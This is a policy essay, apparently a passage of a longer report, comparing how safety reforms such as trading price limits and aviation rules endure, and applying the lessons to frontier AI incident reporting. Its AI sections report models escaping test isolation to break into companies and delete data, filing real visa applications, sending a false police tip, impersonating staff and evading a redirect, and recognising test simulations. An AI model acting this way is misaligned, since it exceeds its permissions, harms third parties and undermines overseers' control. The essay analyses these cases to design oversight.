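Automatic controls avoid part of this problem because nobody has to decide to use them. Under the new overnight price limits, an order outside the band does not go through, as MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026) explains. But someone has to install such controls first, and Knight had not. Reforms can also last without automation. Hospitals have had to report deaths and serious injuries from medical devices since the 1990 act, and that duty depends on people noticing a problem and filling in a form.

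Measurement seems to help controls survive, though causation could run both ways. Regular data let the exchanges find and fix faults in the price limits. But data also accumulate the longer a control lasts, and firms that want to keep the control have a reason to collect data.

### Price limits and the trading database

The most informative contrast is between the price limits and the trading database. Both followed the same crash and had the same regulator, and the exchanges ran both through joint plans.

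The most likely explanation for their different fates is who pays and who benefits. In a Niskanen Center interview, the political scientist Eric Patashnik says a policy is likely to run into trouble if it spreads its benefits thinly and imposes large short-term losses on a particular group. The database fits this description well. Its opponents have also stayed organised. According to Legis1, the American Securities Association reported $90,000 of lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and $70,000 in the third, in filings that listed the database among their subjects. These are small sums in Washington, but the millions of investors who each gain a little from the database have few groups lobbying for them apart from nonprofits such as Better Markets.

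Timing probably made this worse. In the same Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik says the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, struggled early on partly because people noticed its costs at once, while some of its main benefits took three or four years to arrive. Firms likewise paid for the trading database for years before investigators could use all of it.

Two reforms are too few to tell which difference between them mattered most. The database was also larger, slower to build and more intrusive than the price limits. If it had been cheap, it might have caused little controversy even with the same firms paying for it, and an expensive price limit might have ended up in court.

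### Two crashes of the same aircraft

The Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, less than five months apart, both involved the Boeing 737 MAX, the same regulator and the same software fault. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots to follow an existing procedure and let the MAX keep flying. After the Ethiopian crash, regulators around the world grounded the plane within days, and Congress later changed the law. The Lion Air crash killed more people, 189 compared with 157, so the death toll of a single accident cannot explain the difference.

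Repetition probably explains most of the difference. Officials could treat the first Boeing 737 MAX crash as a one-off, but they could hardly do so after the second. The Ethiopian Airlines crew in the second crash had used the cutout switches, as the FAA's directive instructed, and still crashed, which made the directive very hard to defend.

The second crash also brought the combined death toll to 346. This time foreign regulators acted before the FAA, which left it isolated. Airlines and reporters had known about MCAS since November 2018 and knew what to look for. Democrats had taken control of the House in January 2019, and a committee they led produced the fullest investigation. If Congress had been less willing to investigate, regulators might still have grounded the aircraft after the second crash, but the 2020 Act might not have followed.

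This contrast is only about how reform begins. Both crashes led to the same Act, so comparing them cannot show which parts of it will last.

### Getting a control adopted and keeping it

*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) followed major reforms after they became law, a stage most books on reform had neglected. Its six cases were mostly reforms made for the general public without powerful groups behind them. Most of the six lost much of their force, according to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008).

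Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that government programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade. He cited research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell that puts the chance of a programme changing substantially or ending at 4 to 5 percent a year in that period. At this rate, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would change substantially or end within ten years. The figures do not transfer directly to safety rules, and some of the changes must have been improvements. Still, they suggest the price limits have passed their most vulnerable years and the 2020 Act is midway through its own. The trading database fits this pattern less well. The rule behind it dates from 2012 and is still in trouble, perhaps because the system has been complete for only two years.

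Patashnik finds that reforms last when they create supporters with a stake in them, lead people to make investments that are hard to reverse, and weaken or divide opponents. Such investments help explain why the database has survived at all, since FINRA had already given up its older audit trail.

Attention matters much less at this stage. Nobody commented on the SEC's proposal to extend the price limits overnight, and the extension went through anyway. Patashnik points out that coalitions are hard to build around rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, because people cannot see the benefit. Safety controls usually have the same problem. The price limits are an exception, since trading firms see them work every day.

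Victims' families can also help a reform last. Relatives of the MAX passengers were still contesting exemptions for Boeing years after the crashes, whereas the Therac-25 lawsuits ended in settlements. California's SB 243 may keep families involved better than most safety laws do, because the right to sue gives them and their lawyers a continuing interest in the law.

Expiry dates can help or hurt a policy, depending on who supports it. Patashnik would put short time limits on programmes that are likely to win strong supporters quickly, and make the others as permanent as possible. The exchanges' price-limit pilot was close to what he recommends, since the firms it protected could defend it at each of its six extensions. The trading database is the opposite case, because the right to bill brokers for it expires in March 2028 and brokers have little wish to renew that right.

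Patashnik advises considering all this before adopting a policy. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (2020), he and Kent Weaver argue that analysts usually ask whether a policy can pass and seldom ask whether it will build or undermine its own support afterwards.

### Erosion and justified change

A control erodes when it gets weaker but the danger it guards against does not. Weakening or repealing a control is justified if the danger has shrunk, if another control now covers it, or if good evidence shows that the control's burdens outweigh its benefits. People who want a control gone will usually claim one of these, so the evidence for the claim matters more than the claim itself.

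Cost was a fair reason to change the trading database. Atkins complained that its costs had "ballooned beyond belief", according to Randall, and they had risen far above the 2016 estimate. Removing investors' names and addresses also seems justified, because investigators can still get them from brokers. Storing them in the database created a real risk, although the person who called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, is an opponent of the system. The SEC's November proposal would be a justified revision if Congress pays for the database; otherwise it would weaken the reform.

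Waivers are harder to judge. Congress waived the cockpit-warning deadline in return for safety changes to the whole MAX fleet. That trade is reasonable as long as airlines have to meet the October 2029 deadline. If Congress waives that deadline too, the trade will have weakened the reform.

The FAA had some evidence to support returning final aircraft checks to Boeing in July 2026. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff had produced comparable findings for eight months, and that the agency promised to keep auditing production. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, told Reuters that the goal was "not to soften our regulatory compliance requirements" but to make decisions more collaboratively. His statement offers little reassurance, since an agency that was softening its requirements would probably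 say much the same. The timing is a little uncomfortable too, because the FAA was letting Boeing build more aircraft and expected it to ask for further increases. On balance the return looks justified, but it would be easier to trust if the FAA published regular rechecks of aircraft that Boeing had passed.

New technology or market conditions can weaken a control without anyone changing it. Rising share prices made the original market-wide circuit breakers too sensitive. The exchanges needed to revise the thresholds, but they set the new ones too high to halt the flash crash.

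Overnight trading is the latest test. *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the SEC was still publishing rule changes on the Friday before the launch, and that the overnight protections are temporary. The earlier pilot worked well, so temporary rules are no cause for alarm here. But participants at an SEC roundtable warned that a limit band could leave stocks trading at unrealistic values (Clancy, 2026, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*). If important news broke at midnight, a stock might be worth 40 percent less while its limit allowed a fall of only 20 percent. If that happened often, widening the limits would be justified, even though it would look like a retreat.

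The clearest example of a reform being weakened is NHTSA's crash-reporting order, which since 2025 has not required reports of driver-assistance crashes when a vehicle being towed was the only reporting trigger. The danger had not obviously decreased, and no other control replaced the lost reports.

### Hindsight and a small sample

Anyone who already knows which reforms lasted can find a pattern in them. Eight features with two possible values each allow 256 combinations, but there are only 14 reforms here, several of them from the same crash, and just three of the 14 count as lasting. Knowing the outcome can also bias the judgement of each feature. For example, it is easier to conclude that brokers had strong reasons to oppose the trading database after they have gone to court over it.

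Differences in age also complicate the comparison. The three lasting reforms all began by 2010, while the AI companies' measures date from 2025 and 2026 and are too recent to count as lasting, whatever their merits.

This objection weakens the negative findings least. One flash crash shows that lasting reform does not require deaths, though it cannot show that deaths have no effect on the likelihood of such reform. The claim about who pays is less secure because it rests on one close comparison and on Patashnik's work, which mostly concerns other kinds of policy.

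A better test of the explanation is whether it predicts what happens next. If it is right, the overnight price limits should survive with little opposition, and the trading database should face repeated fights over funding even after the SEC takes it over. Ten years of steady funding for the database would be strong evidence against the explanation.

### When a patch is enough

Some failures do not justify a general rule. A rule that cost each of 1,000 firms $1 million a year would have to prevent more than two losses the size of Knight's every year to pay for itself. The trading database may cost more than it is worth. Schiffrin's main example of its success is a $47 million scheme, and the database's original 2025 budget was more than five times that. This comparison is incomplete because the database also serves other investigations and may deter fraud, but nobody seems to have shown that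 its benefits exceed its cost.

A patch is a sensible response when the fault is confined to one product, the firm responsible bears most of the loss and the repair is quick. OpenAI's flattering update is fairly close to such a case. The company withdrew it within days, and a law against flattery would be very hard to write. But the harm fell on users, and other developers could make the same mistake if they train their models on users' approval.

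The missing safeguard is usually a better guide to reform than the fault. Any broker could lack an enforced capital limit, so that problem needed a general rule, whereas only Knight had the Power Peg code and needed to delete it.

This also allows a rule to be narrow. Requiring a hardware interlock on every medical device that contains software would be wasteful, because many could not seriously hurt anyone. A rule for machines that can kill a patient with a single dose would have applied to few manufacturers. If it had covered the metal leaves that shape the beam as well as the beam's strength, it might also have prevented the fatal overdoses at St. Vincent's Hospital in 2005.

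## Reporting duties, outside investigators and automatic limits for frontier AI

Any AI developer could run a security test without proper isolation, just as any broker could lack a capital limit, so the kind of failure behind the 2026 break-ins is well suited to a general rule. So far the rules mainly require developers to report failures, and most of these rules would not have covered the break-ins.

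### What developers must report

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest reporting duty. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for the reports: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta declined, so it has to meet only the Act's vaguer requirement.

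California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers much less. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a realised "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously hurts more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, which is reportable only if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

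New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but thought it was not specific enough, and amendments of March 27, 2026 brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version keeps a 72-hour reporting deadline but drops outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

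| Rules | What to report | Deadline | Recipient | What the recipient can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Documents, access to the model, safety measures, withdrawal from the market |
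| SB 53 | Deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm; some deception by models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, the police or another suitable authority | No changes to a model; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Much the same incidents as SB 53 | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Further reporting, through new regulations; it also enforces parts of the Act |
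| Federal practices | Control incidents and near misses, voluntarily | None in law | Three federal agencies | Nothing |

The federal practices followed an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. It had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A few days later, the task force put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, three agencies that work on technical standards and cybersecurity published voluntary practices for preventing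 and reporting such incidents.

Congress has not turned any of this into law, and it might still remove the state rules. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Senate draft could be worth accepting, since no state can block a model under these laws. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would remove the only binding reporting rules in the country.

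### One break-in under each set of rules

Suppose a model already on sale gets internet access by mistake during a security test. It breaks into a real company and copies and deletes some of the company's data, much as Claude Opus 4.7 did. Nobody is hurt, and the repair costs $2 million.

In the EU, a developer that signed the code would probably have to report this within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach, though it could argue that the damage was not serious. The AI Office could then demand documents and examine the model. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The AI Office could press those developers individually if it thought they were breaking the Act. If the model were unreleased, the developer might not have to report the incident,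 although OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in.

In California the developer would not have to report it. The damage is 0.2 percent of the $1 billion threshold, and Pho reports that officials decided even the Hugging Face break-in fell short. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now thinks California should have adopted the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of catastrophe, even if no catastrophe had occurred. SB 53 does require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the attorney general could seek a penalty if a test broke the developer's own framework.

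The result in New York would probably be the same as in California, at least at first. But New York's new office may consider additional reporting requirements, and could perhaps require reports of break-ins without waiting for the legislature. That makes RAISE more promising than it first appears. The Act gives victims and other private parties no right to sue over violations, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

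The federal practices cover a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in clearly qualifies. The imagined case is less clear, because the tester had asked the model to break into something and had accidentally left the internet connection open. The developer could blame the setup and say the model had crossed no limit. It would have more trouble denying a near miss, which the practices define as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The practices call for a root-cause analysis, but the developer itself would carry it out.

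So only the EU would probably require a report, and nobody could quickly order every developer to isolate its tests.

Reporting deadlines also do little about slow detection. Hoefer reports that another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and that the company noticed only in late September. A 72-hour deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would have saved only a few days after a delay of about two months. A duty to monitor tests as they run would have helped more.

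California may close some of these gaps. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations include wider incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies, compulsory independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). None of this is law yet. If the legislature adopted it, the state could respond to one developer's failure by requiring a change at every developer it regulates.

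### Investigators inside the companies

The laws rely mostly on what developers report, but some companies have started to let outsiders investigate directly. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

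OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR works at both companies, so it may notice when they share a fault. That kind of overlap might have revealed Irregular's misconfiguration sooner.

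Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but METR has less power. Bank examiners work for an agency that can order changes, and the bank cannot send them away, whereas METR is there by agreement and can only publish. METR's staff are still in a better position than Boeing's delegated engineers were, because they do not depend on the company for promotion. The best test of such arrangements will be whether they lead to published, critical reports that the company would have preferred to keep private.

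*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, along with mandatory, voluntary and public channels for reporting them. The obvious model is the NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash and the Boeing door plug failure. It can compel companies to hand over evidence, and it brings the manufacturer's engineers into the investigation because they know the machine best. Its accident reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. It cannot make rules, but the Department of Transportation must respond to its recommendations within 90 days.

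That division of labour would suit AI fairly well. A board could take evidence from every developer and publish one account of a shared fault, which no single developer can do. But a regulator can reject a board's advice, as NHTSA did in the Tempe case when the board asked it to make safety assessments compulsory. An AI board would have even less effect in the United States today, because no federal agency has the power to act on its advice.

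Aviation does not always follow its own model. *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports complaints from safety advocates that national agencies have published too few accident reports to generate useful recommendations. A law creating an AI board should therefore set a deadline for publishing its reports.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

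A board would investigate incidents that somebody had already noticed. Aviation has a separate system for reporting close calls, which was created after one airline's close call was not shared with another. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

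The FAA started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports the next year. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's staff read each report, return the strip that identifies the sender, and remove other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. They also send out alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA pays for the system but does not learn who filed a report, unless it concerns a crime or an accident.

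Confidentiality alone would give people little reason to file a report, so the FAA also offers protection from penalties. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or people with another violation in the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

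Reports of AI incidents could go to a neutral body, as aviation safety reports go to NASA. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count near misses as incidents and compare reporting systems run by regulators with those run by other agencies, using nine case studies from safety-critical industries. Engineers at developers and testing firms might tell a body like NASA about a close call that they would not report to an attorney general who was suing their employer.

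Anonymity would be much harder to provide in frontier AI than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a few frontier developers, so a useful description of an incident would often identify the company. A reporting scheme would therefore have to rely more on legal protection. Hoefer notes that a candid report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer, and GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours for early, honest reporting.

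The NTSB's rule seems a good basis for legally protecting reports of AI incidents. A court could not use a company's report to award damages, but the victim could still sue using other evidence. A company that hid an incident or reported it late would lose the protection. Some plaintiffs would find their cases harder to prove, but without protection many of the reports would probably never be written.

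### Limits that act on their own

Reports and investigations come after the failure. The closest AI equivalent of a price band would be a fixed list, for each test, of the machines the model may contact. An attempt to reach any other machine would fail, and the test would stop until a person had found out why the model had tried. Anthropic's live monitor already works much like this.

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the original's address and went back twice. Nobody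 was harmed, but a hard limit would have ended the test long before they returned the second time.

The summer's break-ins were already notorious by October, yet not every testing firm had learned from them. Both organisations published full accounts although no law required it, and Epoch proposed minimum standards for testers. Neely takes this as evidence that markets develop safety practices first and regulators adopt them later, as happened when fire insurers funded the testing of electrical devices in 1894. That may happen again, but Epoch could publish its account only because it knew about the intrusion, and several victims of the 2026 break-ins did not know they had been broken into.

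Limits on model releases are harder to design than limits on share prices, because prices can be measured directly. A developer could commit in advance to withhold any model that takes severely harmful actions in more than, say, 10 percent of runs of a standard test. In Anthropic's simulated break-in, that limit would have blocked Mythos 5 and the two newer models. But the newer models had recognised the simulation, so their scores may be a poor measure of how they would treat a real company.

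SB 53 already requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. Developers choose these thresholds themselves and can change them, as long as they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. The Market Access Rule is similar and has the same weakness. It lets each broker set its own limits, and Merrill Lynch set one so high that it stopped almost nothing.

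California's recommendations go further and would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. The state has not announced a number for the cap. Test isolation would be a better place to start, because the limit on unauthorised connections should be zero.

Such a limit could be run much as the price bands are. Developers would draft it together, as the exchanges did, and a regulator would approve it, publish how often it triggered and require a review before it expired. Developers already have a forum for some of this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among several of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but adds that it is unclear how they use it.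 Outsiders should have votes on any committee that runs the limit, because companies that have to obey a limit will usually prefer a loose one. Investors and brokers never got votes on the committee that runs the price bands.

### How far the comparison with markets holds

Automatic limits are harder to write for AI models than for share prices. A share price is one number whose meaning has barely changed since 2010, while AI models change within months and people use them for almost anything. A limit written for today's models could soon be useless or hinder harmless work. The causes of the models' behaviour are also hard to establish, and a few companies hold most of the evidence.

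The price bands also began as a pilot, which the SEC extended six times while the exchanges repaired their mistakes. The exchanges acted before anyone agreed on the cause of the crash. A boundary around a test doesn't require agreement on the cause either, because it works whether a model reaches the internet through a setup error, poor training or a misunderstanding. It also works regardless of what the model will eventually be used for.

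The reply works less well for releases. Price bands trigger every trading day, which gives exchanges plenty of data for adjusting them, and developers also run many security tests. But each developer releases only a few major models a year, so a bad release threshold could stay in place for a long time before anyone noticed. A trading pause also lasts only five minutes, while a blocked release might cost a developer months of sales, which would give it a strong reason to fight the rule or train the model to pass the test.

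Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench bad policy and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way out, because its reports will give lawmakers evidence for better rules. This is sensible in principle, but the reporting threshold defeats much of the purpose. California's first annual summary of incidents, due in 2027, could list almost none even after a year with many break-ins. Wider reporting with light penalties would produce more evidence and commit the state to very little.

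Cost is a weaker objection to reporting than to most safety rules. SB 53 requires reports to give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Independent testing would cost far more than reporting. OpenAI supports a stronger law, but a large company can afford rules that would burden a smaller rival, so its support doesn't prove that such rules are cheap. New York charges developers for its office in proportion to their share. This gives the office steady funding, but the companies could complain about the charge, much as brokers complain about the trading database.

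The need for secrecy is a more serious concern, because a detailed report of a break-in can teach attackers how to repeat it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests and allows the state to publish only anonymised totals. That protects the details but leaves other developers with almost nothing to learn from. Software companies first tell the people who need to fix a flaw and publish the details later, and AI regulators could do the same.

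Rules for frontier developers also fail to cover a growing part of the danger. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Frontier reporting laws might never cover such an incident, and no single company could switch off every copy of the model.
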